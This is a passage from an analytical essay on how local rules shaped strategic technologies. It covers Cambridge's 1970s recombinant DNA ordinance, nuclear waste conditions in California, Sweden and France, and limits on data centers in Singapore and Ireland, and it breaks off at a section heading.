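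The race to make human insulin is a better-documented test. Walter Gilbert's Harvard team borrowed MIT's P3 laboratory and by July 1978 had bacteria producing a form of rat insulin. Work on human insulin required P4 containment, which Cambridge did not allow, so Gilbert flew to England with students and equipment and spent a month at Porton Down, the British germ warfare establishment. The Harvard Crimson's *Sorry, It Sort of Leaked* (1978) attributed the attempt's failure to contaminated test tubes. In September a California group that included the company Genentech announced that it had made human insulin, using an artificial gene instead of a natural one. The rules made Gilbert travel to England, but they did not cause the contamination, and his rivals succeeded with a different method.

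Meselson's reference to 12 other NIH-funded research sites allows a rough estimate of the national effect. If Cambridge did as much work as each of them, stopping its research for seven months would have lost the country about 16 days of work. If Cambridge did three times as much, the loss would have been about six weeks. Both figures are too high, because P1 and P2 work continued and some scientists moved. The ban on P4 work could have mattered more in the long run, but only while the NIH considered such strict containment necessary for experiments.

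### The federal rules loosen

In 1978 the NIH lowered the containment levels for many experiments, after scientists testified that they had exaggerated the danger and evidence grew that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not colonize a healthy gut. Jonathan King, a biologist at MIT, objected that the agency had no program to measure the risks it was now discounting.

Cambridge's terms did not loosen as fast as the federal rules. The ordinance adopted any amendment the NIH made, but the Biohazards Committee had to approve each experiment that the NIH had moved to a lower containment level than in 1976. *Send In The Clones* (Chira, 1978) reported that in October 1978 Harvard was about to open a $600,000 laboratory that might have more safeguards than the new federal rules required. Still, the city had tied most of its conditions to a federal standard, so the NIH could weaken them without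 a vote in Cambridge. A later version of the ordinance addresses one form of this risk by keeping the last NIH guidelines in force in the city if the NIH ever abolishes them (Cambridge Public Health Department, *Recombinant DNA Ordinance Cambridge MA*, 2022).

Harvard meanwhile helped form a lobbying group, Friends of DNA, and pressed Congress for a law that would apply the federal rules to everyone, including companies, and override stricter local rules. The House bill included the override, but Senator Edward Kennedy's bill did not, because he thought communities should be free to set stricter rules. A White House adviser also hesitated to support the override because Cambridge seemed to have found a workable compromise.

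None of the bills became law. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015) attributes this partly to hostility between two House committee chairmen. Fear of the technology was also fading, which left less reason to legislate. Cambridge kept its powers, and private companies remained outside the federal rules.

The Cambridge case is a weak test of the prediction that governments remove local vetoes over strategic technologies. Harvard asked for federal law to override local rules so that its researchers would be spared red tape, and the federal officials involved did not treat a few months' delay in Cambridge as a threat to the nation.

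### Whether the rules attracted the industry

Cambridge later became the center of the world's densest cluster of biotechnology firms. *Consensus from Controversy* (Feldman and Lowe, 2008) argues that the strict ordinance helped by creating an unexpectedly "business friendly environment" that anchored the industry. Scheffler makes a similar argument from company records. A simpler explanation is that professors at Harvard and MIT founded many of the firms and wanted to work near their laboratories.

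Biogen, founded in 1978 by European and American scientists, was the first company to choose Cambridge. Its American advisers told their European colleagues that being close to MIT or Harvard was "of key importance," which in practice meant Cambridge. The need to be near the universities had limited the search to a few towns before anyone compared rules. A finance executive accepted that Cambridge's rules were stricter than those elsewhere in the country. But he had found no suitable site in neighboring Somerville, officials in Malden had raised concerns, and Cambridge had already been through its public dispute over the research.

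Regulation had also broken down by 1979. The Biohazards Committee had lost too many members to enforce anything, and the city had accidentally repealed the 1977 ordinance a year after passing it. Biogen's inquiry revealed the mistake. The company came for the location, since there was no working system of regulation to attract it, and then helped to write the rules.

Biogen wanted to grow bacteria in far larger volumes than a university would, and neighbors worried about century-old wooden sewers that leaked into basements. The company agreed to sterilize its waste, monitor its workers' health, admit inspectors and pay fees. But it refused to reapply for its permit every year, because the city could then have closed a plant that had cost millions of dollars. In April 1981 the council passed a new ordinance by eight votes to one, with Vellucci opposed. The ordinance required yearly inspections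 instead of yearly permit applications, and The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA* reported that it also made firms pay for the enforcement staff.

The Genetics Institute, a firm founded by a Harvard professor, is the best evidence that a lack of rules could deter a company from a town where it was otherwise willing to locate. Its founders wanted to be within 15 minutes of Harvard by public transport and first chose Somerville, which had no ordinance. About 200 residents came to a meeting in early 1981, the aldermen refused a permit, and the firm gave up the site. It then tried Boston, which also had no rules, and faced hundreds of angry residents in the Mission Hill neighborhood. It settled in Cambridge in 1982.

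But the firm's first two choices were places without regulation, and it did manage to open in Boston. By the time it left, Boston had passed an ordinance much like Cambridge's, so a wish for clear rules cannot by itself explain the move. The Boston building had no room for manufacturing.

California is a useful test of Feldman and Lowe's claim because it also had leading universities but did not have Cambridge's rules. Genentech chose South San Francisco partly to avoid demands for regulation in places like Berkeley, and Cetus put its recombinant DNA laboratories in Emeryville for a similar reason. An industry grew there too, at first faster than in Massachusetts. Strict local regulation was therefore not necessary for a biotechnology industry, though it might still have helped one.

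Scheffler's evidence from banks supports a limited version of the claim. Laboratories cost up to four times as much as ordinary offices and were hard to convert to other uses, so lenders worried that a public outcry might stop a project halfway. Some asked the Biohazards Committee for proof that it had approved a firm. A careful lender would ask for this wherever the law required a permit, but a permit from a town that had already settled its dispute probably reassured lenders more than the lack of any law in a town still open to one. By 2024, 90 communities in the Boston area had adopted rules, often with the industry's encouragement, so the spread of rules is partly a result of the industry's growth and cannot simply count as a cause of it.

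Firms came to the Boston area because of its universities. The rules may have influenced which town they chose. The rules also gave Cambridge something to bargain with, since Biogen's only plausible alternative was a ten-minute drive away.

The bargain also survived an accident. On June 4, 1982, a Biogen technician poured five gallons of engineered *E. coli* down a sink, which was close to what people had feared in 1976. Biogen insisted that the bacteria were not dangerous, and its president took water samples from the sewers. The company still opened its pilot plant the next year. By then Cambridge badly needed jobs and taxes, and Vellucci, a former opponent, had changed his mind. The Genetics Institute's chief executive recalled that before a 1982 hearing, Vellucci told him privately, "I'm going to roast you," but added that he wanted the company in the city.

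### The questions the board left out

The review board declined to take up philosophical questions about genetic engineering, which it considered "beyond the scope of our charge." Sullivan had asked it only whether P3 research might harm public health in Cambridge. Critics thought this left out the most important questions. One geneticist wrote in Science for the People's *Recombinant DNA* that he refused to use the technique at all because he expected the technology to have profound and harmful effects on society, not because a microbe might escape. He had been warning since 1969 that such research could lead to the genetic engineering of people.

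Others objected to commercial control. George Wald, a Harvard biologist and Nobel laureate, pointed out that some pioneers of the research sat on the boards of companies that hoped to profit from it. A court had recently allowed researchers to patent new microorganisms. The geneticist George Church, who worked in Gilbert's laboratory, later complained that nearly all the debate concerned accidental release and hardly any of it concerned people who might engineer a dangerous organism on purpose.

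Part of this criticism has good answers. The city's power came from public health law, so a decision about the ethics of altering human genes would have been easy to challenge in court or escape by moving. Residents could also settle the narrow question with evidence. Wald and Meselson disagreed about the research, yet both praised the board's work. A panel that had to decide whether humans should redesign living things might never have reached a verdict, let alone a unanimous one. The board did take a position on who should decide, writing that such choices should not rest with "the inner circles of the scientific establishment."

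These replies work less well for commercial control. A city can reasonably ask what it will get from a company that uses its sewers and fire service, and in 1981 Cambridge did. One councilor asked, "Why should we pay for the profits of private industry?" and the city billed the firms for enforcement. But even Krimsky, when he testified about Biogen, asked for another safety measure, independent monitoring of its wastewater. The bargaining never covered who owned the discoveries or what the drugs would cost. Scheffler finds that by then the activist groups had mostly turned to global issues such as cloning and genetic screening, and were largely absent when Cambridge decided how to welcome the industry.

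## Nuclear power in California, Sweden and France

In 1976 California barred its electric utilities from building more nuclear plants until the federal government had solved the problem of nuclear waste. The utilities could not meet that condition themselves, whereas the universities in Cambridge could meet most of the city's conditions by changing how they worked. Sweden passed a similar law a year later, and its utilities satisfied it within three years. France set no such condition and built far more reactors than either. Protesters in all three places raised much the same objections, including the danger of accidents, the waste, and the small circle of experts who made the decisions.

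All three also had strong reasons to want reactors. Oil prices roughly quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74, and both France and Sweden depended on imported oil. Sweden imported about 75 percent of its energy, according to *Nuclear politics in Sweden*. It also imported all of its uranium, because communities kept vetoing mines on its large deposits. In the United States, Congress had promoted nuclear power since 1954. Governments had little reason to fear a rival's lead in reactors, unlike in weapons testing, and worried more about depending on foreign fuel.

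### California's waste condition

Operators must regularly replace a reactor's fuel, and the spent fuel stays dangerously radioactive for thousands of years. American utilities stored it in pools of water beside their reactors. They built the pools small because they expected to send the fuel away for reprocessing, which separates reusable uranium and plutonium from the waste. Reprocessing never developed as they had hoped, and the pools began to fill. A plant whose pool was full would have to shut down.

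Opponents of nuclear power collected enough signatures to put Proposition 15 on California's ballot in June 1976. It would have barred new plants until there was a permanent way to dispose of the waste, and it would also have restricted existing plants. The legislature passed milder laws that would take effect only if the proposition failed, and voters then rejected the proposition by about two to one. The opponents therefore still won some conditions, probably because they could take a proposal to voters without the legislature's approval.

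The most important of these laws barred the state's Energy Commission from certifying a new nuclear plant until it found that the federal government had approved a proven technology for permanently disposing of high-level waste. The legislature could overrule that finding. Utilities could build larger pools to store spent fuel, but they could not open a national waste repository, so the condition in effect stopped them from building new plants.

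The law exempted certain plants, including four reactors already under construction. These reactors, two at San Onofre and two at Diablo Canyon, began commercial operation between 1983 and 1986. The condition applied to Sundesert, a two-reactor plant that San Diego Gas & Electric planned to build in the desert. The legislature refused to exempt it, and the utility gave up in 1978. Pacific Gas & Electric had spent at least $10 million preparing another plant before it filed a notice that it intended to apply.

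### Why the Supreme Court upheld it

Pacific Gas & Electric and Southern California Edison sued in 1978, arguing that the federal Atomic Energy Act pre-empted the state's law. They won in the trial court, lost on appeal, and lost again at the US Supreme Court in *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983). All nine justices agreed on the result. *California Need Not Go Nuclear* (Tarlock, 1983) reports that this surprised many observers, because the Court had deferred to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety agency, in two other nuclear cases that term.

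The Court held that Congress had divided the regulation of nuclear power between the federal government and the states. Only the federal government could regulate radiation safety. The states kept their traditional authority over electric utilities, including decisions about whether a new plant was needed, what kind it should be and what customers should pay. A state that stopped construction because it thought reactors were dangerous would be intruding on federal authority.

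The case therefore depended on why California had passed its law. A legislative report had described the waste problem as "largely economic or the result of poor planning." On this view, nobody could estimate what a reactor's power would cost until the government had chosen a disposal method, and expensive plants might have to close if their spent-fuel pools filled up. The Court accepted that the law's purpose was economic.

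The utilities had reason to doubt that the law's purpose was economic, because it had grown out of Proposition 15, which openly referred to the threat to California's land and people. The Court declined to look for the legislators' real motives, partly because different members vote for the same bill for different reasons. It also saw little point in doing so, because a state could still stop nuclear construction by ruling each proposed plant uneconomic.

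The utilities also pointed out that the NRC had decided in 1977 to keep licensing reactors despite the uncertainty over waste. The Court answered that this decision meant only that it was safe to build reactors, and did not require anyone to build them. Finally, the utilities said that California was frustrating a national policy of promoting nuclear power. The Court agreed that Congress had such a policy but found that it had left the states enough authority for nuclear development "to be slowed or even stopped for economic reasons." Two justices would also have let a state refuse reactors simply because it feared a meltdown.

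Congress had just passed up a chance to take this power away. In 1982 the Senate added a clause to a nuclear waste bill declaring that the bill itself satisfied any legal requirement for an approved disposal technology, which would have met California's condition. The House removed the clause so that federal law would not override the states, and the final act left it out. The prediction that national governments remove local vetoes over strategic technologies did not hold here, perhaps because the country could burn coal instead. The states also wanted to keep their authority over utilities, and about 30 of them filed briefs supporting California.

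### Sweden's "absolutely safe" storage

The Swedish parliament approved a program of thirteen reactors in 1975. The next year Thorbjörn Fälldin, whose Centre Party opposed nuclear power, became prime minister in a coalition with two parties that supported it. According to Folkkampanjen, a Swedish anti-nuclear group, his partners would join only if he let a finished reactor, Barsebäck 2, start up. The Centre Party then wrote the Stipulation Act, a law meant to end the expansion. Parliament passed it in April 1977, when six reactors were running.

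The law barred owners from fueling most of the remaining reactors without the government's permission. An owner could get permission by signing a contract for reprocessing the spent fuel and showing "how and where" the resulting waste could go into "absolutely safe" final storage. The owner could instead show the same for unreprocessed spent fuel.

Swedish owners had only to show how storage could work, without waiting for anyone to approve or build it, even though "absolutely safe" sounds like a harder standard than California's. The country's four nuclear utilities set up a joint project, KBS, to produce the plan. *Model or Muddle?*, a study of Swedish waste policy, finds that the law forced the industry to move quickly because the Ringhals 3 reactor was waiting for its license. A nearly finished reactor earns nothing while idle, so delay gave the owners more reason to meet the terms.

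The project's first report, published before the end of 1977, proposed sealing reprocessing waste in glass and burying it deep in bedrock. The owner of Ringhals 3 signed reprocessing contracts with a French state company and applied for permission. In October 1978 the cabinet asked for more drilling to show that suitable rock existed, and the coalition soon collapsed over nuclear policy. The nuclear inspectorate accepted the additional evidence in March 1979, although most of the geologists it consulted were not convinced.

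The plan satisfied the law without necessarily solving the waste problem. Åhäll, Lindström and colleagues, who opposed the industry, call its claim to have solved the problem a public relations ploy. They quote a power companies' organization that wrote in 1986 that the utilities had provided "proof" of safe disposal. Nobody had buried any spent fuel by then. The government did not approve a repository until 2022, and that one used a later version of the method, as Lindahl's *Final disposal for used nuclear fuel* describes.

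Judging roughly from that date, the owners of Sweden's last six reactors might have waited more than forty years for permission under California's test, which required a proven technology with government approval. Under a test like Sweden's, a Californian utility could at least have hired geologists and submitted a plan.

The wording made a difference, and so did who decided whether a plan was good enough. If the Centre Party had governed alone, it could have used the words "absolutely safe" to reject every application. Developers could meet the Swedish condition partly because ministers who wanted the reactors judged the evidence.

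### The referendum and the 2010 end date

On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Sweden's Social Democrats, who had supported the nuclear program, then agreed to a referendum on it, and parliament stopped owners from fueling new reactors until the vote.

Swedish voters chose among three options in a referendum on March 23, 1980. The first was to complete the twelve reactors then running, finished or under construction, and eventually phase them out (18.9 percent). The second was to do the same but add public ownership and energy saving (39.1 percent). The third was to stop the expansion and close the six running reactors within ten years (38.7 percent). No option allowed more than twelve reactors. Parliament treated the result as approval for twelve and set 2010 as the date for closing the last of them, assuming that each would run for about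 25 years.

This settlement capped the number of reactors and set an end date for nuclear power. Ringhals 3 received its fuel in 1980, more than two years after its owner had applied, and the last two reactors opened in 1985. By then, Sweden had twice as many reactors as when the Stipulation Act was passed.

Sweden did not keep to its 2010 deadline for closing all its reactors. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, parliament planned to begin closures in the mid-1990s, but it dropped that plan in 1991. A political agreement in 1997 abandoned the 2010 deadline and required the two Barsebäck reactors to close. They shut in 1999 and 2005, and the state compensated their owner. Ten reactors were still running in 2010, when parliament voted 174 to 172 to let owners replace them. The owners closed four of the ten by the end of 2020, mainly because low electricity prices had made them unprofitable.

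Swedish politicians gave up little by promising in 1980 to close reactors thirty years later. By the deadline, the reactors were supplying about two-fifths of Sweden's electricity, and their owners could demand compensation for closing them early. The limit of twelve reactors was easier to keep because nobody had to give up a working plant, and Sweden has never opened a thirteenth power reactor under the program.

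### The Messmer plan and Plogoff

In March 1974 the French prime minister, Pierre Messmer, announced that the country would order thirteen large reactors within two years and more after that. Parliament did not vote on the plan. Électricité de France (EDF), the state-owned utility, ordered series of nearly identical reactors from a single main supplier. Each site needed a public inquiry, where residents could give their views but had no power to bargain, because the government could approve a plant whatever they said.

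Opponents therefore turned to demonstrations. In July 1977 tens of thousands marched on Creys-Malville, where EDF and foreign partners were building an experimental reactor. A police grenade killed a marcher, Vital Michalon, and construction continued.

Opponents had more success at Plogoff, on the coast of Brittany, where EDF planned four reactors. When the inquiry opened early in 1980, local people burned its documents. Officials brought new copies in vans that served as temporary town halls, and riot police fought with residents for six weeks. The inquiry still endorsed the plant. But François Mitterrand had promised to cancel the plant if he became president, and he canceled it soon after winning the election of May 1981.

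The people of Plogoff won because a candidate who wanted votes like theirs gained the power to block the plant, which they did not have themselves. This fits the prediction that protesters need to influence someone with a veto. Mitterrand's government also paused work at several other sites, but let most of it resume after a debate in parliament that autumn.

By the end of 1999 EDF had connected 58 reactors of the main type to the grid. Nuclear power's share of French electricity rose from about 8 percent in 1974 to about 75 percent in 1990. The four reactors at Plogoff would have increased the number of reactors by 7 percent, but cancelling them probably reduced French output by much less than that. Demand had grown more slowly than EDF forecast, so EDF had more capacity than it needed, and in the 1980s the government cut new orders from about six a year to one or fewer.

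### Did political institutions decide the outcome?

The following table compares the three places. Construction times run from the first building work to commercial operation.

| | California | Sweden | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key decision | 1976 waste law | 1977 waste law, 1980 referendum | 1974 Messmer plan |
| Reactors ordered afterward | none | none | about 50 |
| Reactors completed afterward | 4 | 6 | 58 by 1999 |
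| Prominent cancellations | 2 at Sundesert | the planned thirteenth | 4 at Plogoff |
| Construction time of those completed | 9–17 years | 5–10 years | 5–16 years |
| Nuclear share of electricity, mid-2020s | 9% | about 30% | about two-thirds |

The political scientist Herbert Kitschelt offered the best-known explanation for such differences in *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986), which compared France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. He asked how open each political system was to new demands, for example through its parties, legislature and interest groups, and how well each government could carry out its policies. That ability depends on how centralized the state is, how much control it has over industry and how far courts can interfere.

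Kitschelt classed France as closed to new demands and strong at carrying out policy. Its opponents had few ways to influence policy, so they confronted the police at building sites, and the program went ahead. In Sweden, which was open and strong, opponents worked through parties and a referendum, and the government could enforce the resulting compromise. The United States was open but weak, with many agencies, courts and states that could obstruct a plant. American opponents could delay projects more easily than they could win a new national energy policy. West Germany was closed but weak, which led to both violent protests and long court delays.

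The theory explains the form protests took better than the number of reactors each country built. It sorts four countries into four combinations of openness and strength, so each country is the only example of its type, and any other difference between them could explain the results equally well. France, for example, had little coal or oil and a single national utility, while the United States had plenty of coal and dozens of utilities that had to raise private money.

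Kolb's *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements* examined anti-nuclear movements in 18 wealthy countries before Chernobyl. He found that institutions mattered, but so did public opinion, conflict among political leaders and how achievable a movement's goals were. The importance of these factors also varied with what the movement wanted. In Sweden, the Stipulation Act that helped nuclear opponents resulted more from a divided cabinet than from any permanent feature of the constitution.

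### Why American reactors became so expensive

Economics may explain the American result with little contribution from protest. American utilities canceled more than 100 reactors, many of them in states with no waste condition, and completed none ordered after 1973.

Slower growth in electricity demand accounts for many of the cancellations. American electricity use had been growing by about 7 percent a year, which doubles it in ten years. After the oil shock, growth fell to less than half that rate. At 2.5 percent a year, doubling takes 28 years. A utility that had ordered a reactor in 1972 to meet demand in 1982 might not need it until the 1990s. Utilities also canceled coal plants, and anti-nuclear protests did not cause those cancellations.

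Weak demand explains less well why the reactors that utilities finished cost so much. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) collected costs for 349 reactors in seven countries. Among American reactors begun between 1967 and 1972 and finished before Three Mile Island, costs nearly tripled. French costs rose much more slowly, and South Korean costs fell. The paper concludes that nuclear power does not have to become more expensive as a country builds more of it, and that the trend depends on national policies and industries.

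Koomey, Hultman and Grubler replied in 2017 that the study had used the wrong measure. It counted *overnight cost*, which is what a plant would cost if it were built in one night, with no interest to pay. Suppose a plant has an overnight cost of $3 billion, and the utility borrows at 8 percent and spends the money evenly. With interest, the total is about $3.8 billion if construction takes six years and about $4.9 billion if it takes twelve. The overnight cost is the same in both cases, so it omits much of the cost of delay. The critics also questioned the South Korean figures, which outsiders could not easily check. Both objections weaken the international comparison, but neither changes the finding that American costs rose sharply.

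Regulation is one explanation for that rise. The number of federal safety rules grew quickly in the 1970s, and utilities often had to redesign plants halfway through building them. Diablo Canyon's first reactor took 17 years. Geologists found an offshore fault after work had begun, so engineers had to strengthen the plant against larger earthquakes. In 1981 the utility discovered that engineers had used the wrong diagrams for some of that work. Opponents fought the plant in hearings and blockaded its gates throughout, but the fault and the diagram error would have delayed it even without them.

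Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) found in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* that more than half of the rise in American construction costs between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect expenses, such as engineering services and the supervision of workers, rather than from the reactor and other hardware. They also found that the cost of the containment building, the thick shell around a reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. Safety rules accounted for only part of that increase. Another large part came from lower productivity, as workers installed less steel and concrete per hour.

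It is hard to separate the effects of regulation from other causes of low productivity. A crew's productivity falls if it has to wait for an inspector or redo a wall to meet a new rule, but it also falls if the crew has to wait because the manager ordered the wrong parts. Regulation causes only the first kind of delay, but both look the same in a record of hours worked. The study is therefore good evidence that written safety standards do not explain the whole increase, but weaker evidence of how much regulation cost in total.

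France's experience also suggests that opponents did not cause most of the problem. Its last reactors of the 1980s and 1990s took far longer to build than its first, although protesters had gained no power to block them. EDF started building again in 2007, and its reactor at Flamanville took 17 years to reach the grid, as long as the first reactor at Diablo Canyon.

California's condition therefore resembles the Granger laws, which took effect just as a financial panic was stopping railroad construction everywhere. When the Supreme Court upheld the condition, the New York Times ran a story headlined "Little Effect Seen From Reactor Ban," cited in *States in Energy Regulation* (1983). No American utility had ordered a reactor since 1978. The trial court had found that the two companies would revive their plans if the law were struck down, but the companies told the Supreme Court that they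 would not build in California unless most of the state's certification system were struck down too. The law probably helped to end Sundesert, but most of the plants it prohibited after that would not have been built anyway.

### The rules in 2026

California's condition is still in force, and neither the state nor the federal government has found that a proven disposal technology exists, according to the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *AB 2647* (2026). Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada for a repository, but the project stalled. Diablo Canyon, the state's only working nuclear plant, was due to close by 2025, but the legislature allowed it to run until 2030.

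The law may now be holding back more nuclear development than it did in 1983. Bloomberg Government's *California Reconsiders Nuclear Amid AI Power Supply Crunch* (2026) describes growing pressure on the law from AI's demand for electricity and the state's climate goals. A bill introduced in February would have exempted newer reactor designs. ExchangeMonitor's *California lawmakers backtrack on removing state nuclear ban* (2026) reported that by May legislators had reduced the bill to a study of whether new reactors would be worthwhile. Governor Gavin Newsom signed that version in September, and the study is due by January 2028. The bill's opponents used the Supreme Court's economic argument that nobody can work out the full cost of a reactor without knowing where its waste will go.

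New Jersey has eased a similar restriction more directly. Its old law tied new plants to a waste disposal standard that the governor's office said "cannot be met," according to Bloomberg Government's *NJ Opens Door to Nuclear, as NY Lawmakers Weigh Hitting Pause*. A new law lets officials approve a plant if it can store its waste safely under federal rules. Utilities already do that, so the change from "disposal" to "storage" replaced a halt with a condition that developers can meet.

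Sweden has gone from phasing out reactors to funding new ones. It abolished its limit of ten reactors in 2024. World Nuclear News' *Swedish state taking majority stake in Videberg Kraft* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the government decided to take 60 percent of a company that plans three small reactors near Ringhals. The European Commission must still approve the state's support, and the government expects that approval in late 2027, according to Demokraatti's *Ruotsi päätti tukea uutta ydinenergiahanketta* (2026). Regeringskansliet's *En mer ändamålsenlig prövning av kärntekniska anläggningar* sets out the government's faster approval route, which would still require the consent of the affected municipalities.

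In November 2026 the Centre Party, which wrote the Stipulation Act to stop new reactors, joined a governing coalition that promised to continue building them, according to *New Swedish government to maintain nuclear focus* (Cunnane, 2026). Days later a government inquiry proposed that the state compensate owners if political decisions close their reactors (Regeringskansliet, 2026, *Utredning föreslår statlig ersättning om kärnkraftsreaktorer avvecklas på grund av politiska beslut*). If parliament agrees, the state will have to compensate owners whose reactors close because of a future end date like the one set in 1980.

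## Limits on data centers in Singapore and Ireland

Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019. In 2021, Ireland's energy regulator issued rules that in practice closed the Dublin area to new ones, though it never announced a halt. Both countries later allowed new data centers again, with conditions. Demand for data centers rose quickly while both limits were in place, so a slowdown is easier to trace to policy than in California, where weak demand for electricity makes it hard to tell what the nuclear condition achieved. Both limits also began before the American dispute over AI data centers, so there are several years of results to examine.

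### Why a small grid gives the state control

Ireland's record electricity demand is 6.02 gigawatts. A data center drawing 100 megawatts would add about 1.7 percent to that peak. In Texas, where the record is about 85 gigawatts, the same data center would add about 0.1 percent. A few such projects can use up a small grid's spare capacity, so officials have a strong reason to examine each one.

In both countries, few bodies share the decision on new data centers. In Ireland, two network companies, EirGrid and ESB Networks, make the connection offers under rules set by one regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU). In Singapore, the government makes the decision and also owns most of the land. A developer that an American county turns away can try the next county, but one that Singapore turns away has to build in another country. The limit is therefore firm within Singapore,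 but it does little to stop the developer from building in the Malaysian state of Johor, about a kilometer away across a strait.

### Singapore's pause and competitions

Singapore's Economic Development Board explained when it reopened applications in July 2022 that the government had paused new data centers because they use a great deal of scarce land, water and energy. The pause did not cover projects already approved, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Singapore selects Equinix, Microsoft, AirTrunk and GDS for 80MW data center trial*. Rajah & Tann's *Building Green Data Centres* (2022) put the country's capacity at about 1,000 megawatts in 2021, and by 2024 the government counted more than 1,400. If the two figures are comparable, capacity grew by about 12 percent a year while developers finished projects they had already started.

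Singapore's government set a fixed amount of new capacity and made companies compete for it, rather than going back to ordinary approvals. The first round drew more than 20 bids, according to Mingtiandi's *Singapore picks AirTrunk, Equinix, GDS and Microsoft in data centre pilot programme*. In July 2023 the government awarded about 80 megawatts to four winners: Equinix, Microsoft, the Chinese operator GDS, and a partnership between AirTrunk and ByteDance.

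In a 2024 roadmap, the government promised at least 300 megawatts more. The agencies had said in 2023 that they aimed to allocate further capacity within 12 to 18 months, but the second competition opened only in December 2025, almost a year after that period ended. EDB's *Four data centre proposals selected* (2026) announced in August that Digital Realty, Equinix, Keppel and ST Telemedia had each provisionally received 50 megawatts, again from a field of more than 20. All four must build on Jurong Island, an industrial site where a state agency is developing a low-carbon data center park. The government will consider in 18 to 24 months whether to hold another round.

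EDB's *Launch of second data centre* (2025) set out how officials would judge the bids:

- **Efficiency.** A site's *power usage effectiveness*, its total energy use divided by the energy its computers use, must be 1.25 or better at full load. If the computers draw 50 megawatts, cooling and everything else may draw at most 12.5.
- **Clean power.** At least half of the power must come from approved sources, such as biomethane, low-carbon hydrogen or solar panels built into the walls.
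- **Economic value.** Applicants state how much they will invest and spend, and propose research, training or partnerships that would help other firms in Singapore.
- **Strategic value.** They also explain how the project would strengthen Singapore as a center for AI and international data traffic.

The first two items include minimum standards that anyone can check. Officials judge bids on the rest "holistically," without a published points formula. The clean power rule is also stricter than in the first round, as the law firm Withers' *Singapore's second data centre call for application* (2026) points out. With so many bidders for each place, the government could set stricter terms without running out of applicants.

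Unlike tradable permits, this quantity condition favors the projects officials value most, which may not be the most profitable. It lets the government ask for things a fee would not buy, such as a research program. But a company can promise research it would have done anyway. Established operators also have an advantage because they know best what officials want to hear, and one of them, Equinix, won in both rounds.

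The number of bids suggests that the limit holds back building. If 20 applicants had each wanted 50 megawatts in 2026, they would have asked for five times what was on offer. Applicants bid even though construction in Singapore cost $14.53 per watt in 2025, or about $730 million for a 50-megawatt site, second only to Tokyo, according to JD Supra's *Singapore Announces Data Center Capacity Allocation Call*. The limit is not absolute, however, because a separate scheme lets companies negotiate for capacity if they offer exceptional benefits to the country.

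### How much building moved to Johor

In the roughly five years before the pause took hold, Singapore approved about 770 megawatts of data center capacity on state industrial land, or around 150 a year. At that pace, it would have approved about 1,000 megawatts from the start of 2020 to August 2026. The two competitions awarded a total of 280 megawatts, so the limit may have kept about 700 out of Singapore. This estimate leaves out any capacity awarded through the separate scheme, and the old pace might have been hard to sustain on a crowded island.

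Industry estimates put Johor's operating data center capacity at about 10 megawatts in 2021 and several hundred by 2025, with more than a gigawatt under construction or planned. JD Supra links this growth to Singapore's scarce land, planning controls and environmental rules, which led global technology firms to look across the border.

Johor's growth is therefore large enough to cancel out Singapore's whole shortfall. Whether it did depends on how much of it would otherwise have gone to Singapore:

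| Johor capacity that would otherwise have gone to Singapore | Shortfall left across the two places |
|---|---|
| None | 700 MW |
| 350 MW | 350 MW |
| 700 MW | none |

The first row is hard to believe. Data can travel between Johor and Singapore almost instantly, and Johor had attracted hardly any data centers before Singapore stopped approving them. But the AI boom began soon after the pause, and Johor offered cheap land for campuses of several hundred megawatts, which Singapore would have struggled to fit. Some of those campuses would have gone to Johor even without the pause. Based on the timing and distances, my best guess is that the truth lies in the lower half of the table, with most of the refused capacity reappearing nearby.

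When developers built in Johor instead of Singapore, the emissions and water use moved there too. Malaysia burns more coal for electricity than Singapore, which relies mostly on gas, so a pause that Singapore justified partly by its climate commitments may have raised overall emissions. Johor has since begun rejecting some applications, partly because of the water the data centers would use. If it keeps doing so, developers will have fewer chances to build there, and Singapore's limit will hold back more of the region's growth.

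### Ireland closes the Dublin area

*Potential impact of the Large Energy User Connection Policy* (Bonserio and Daly, 2026) dates the halt on new connections in Dublin to 2020. On November 23, 2021, the CRU issued formal rules for how the network companies should assess data centers (Oireachtas, 2024, a parliamentary answer). The companies had to consider whether the site was in a part of the grid already short of capacity, whether the developer would bring its own generation, and whether the data center could cut its demand when the grid was under strain.

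The CRU said a moratorium would be inappropriate and contrary to government policy. But the companies could offer a connection only if it suited the needs of the whole system, and the law firm William Fry concludes that the criteria for a connection were onerous enough to amount to a moratorium.

Data centers' share of Ireland's electricity nevertheless kept rising every year. The figures below come from the Central Statistics Office (CSO), and the growth rates are calculated from them.

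| Year | Data centers (GWh) | Growth on previous year | Share of metered electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,240 | – | 5% |
| 2016 | 1,482 | 20% | 6% |
| 2017 | 1,762 | 19% | 7% |
| 2018 | 2,182 | 24% | 8% |
| 2019 | 2,490 | 14% | 9% |
| 2020 | 3,030 | 22% | 11% |
| 2021 | 4,012 | 32% | 14% |
| 2022 | 5,273 | 31% | 18% |
| 2023 | 6,339 | 20% | 21% |
| 2024 | 6,973 | 10% | 22% |
| 2025 | 7,663 | 10% | 23% |

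Consumption kept rising because the rules applied to new connections, and the network companies honored their existing contracts. In 2021 Ireland had about 900 megawatts of data centers and another 255 under construction, according to Capacity's *Regulator puts the brakes on Ireland's 23bn data centre market*.

A data center also takes years to fill with computers. Bonserio and Daly assume that a new site uses 10 percent of its capacity in its first year and 80 percent from its fifth year on. On that assumption, a 100-megawatt site that opened in 2021 would have used about 88 gigawatt-hours that year and 700 in 2025, all under its original grid connection.

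These two facts could explain the entire increase. Irish data centers drew an average of about 460 megawatts in 2021 and 875 in 2025. The 2025 figure is 76 percent of the 1,155 megawatts of capacity that was running or under construction in 2021, close to the share that Bonserio and Daly expect mature sites to use.

### How much of the slowdown survives

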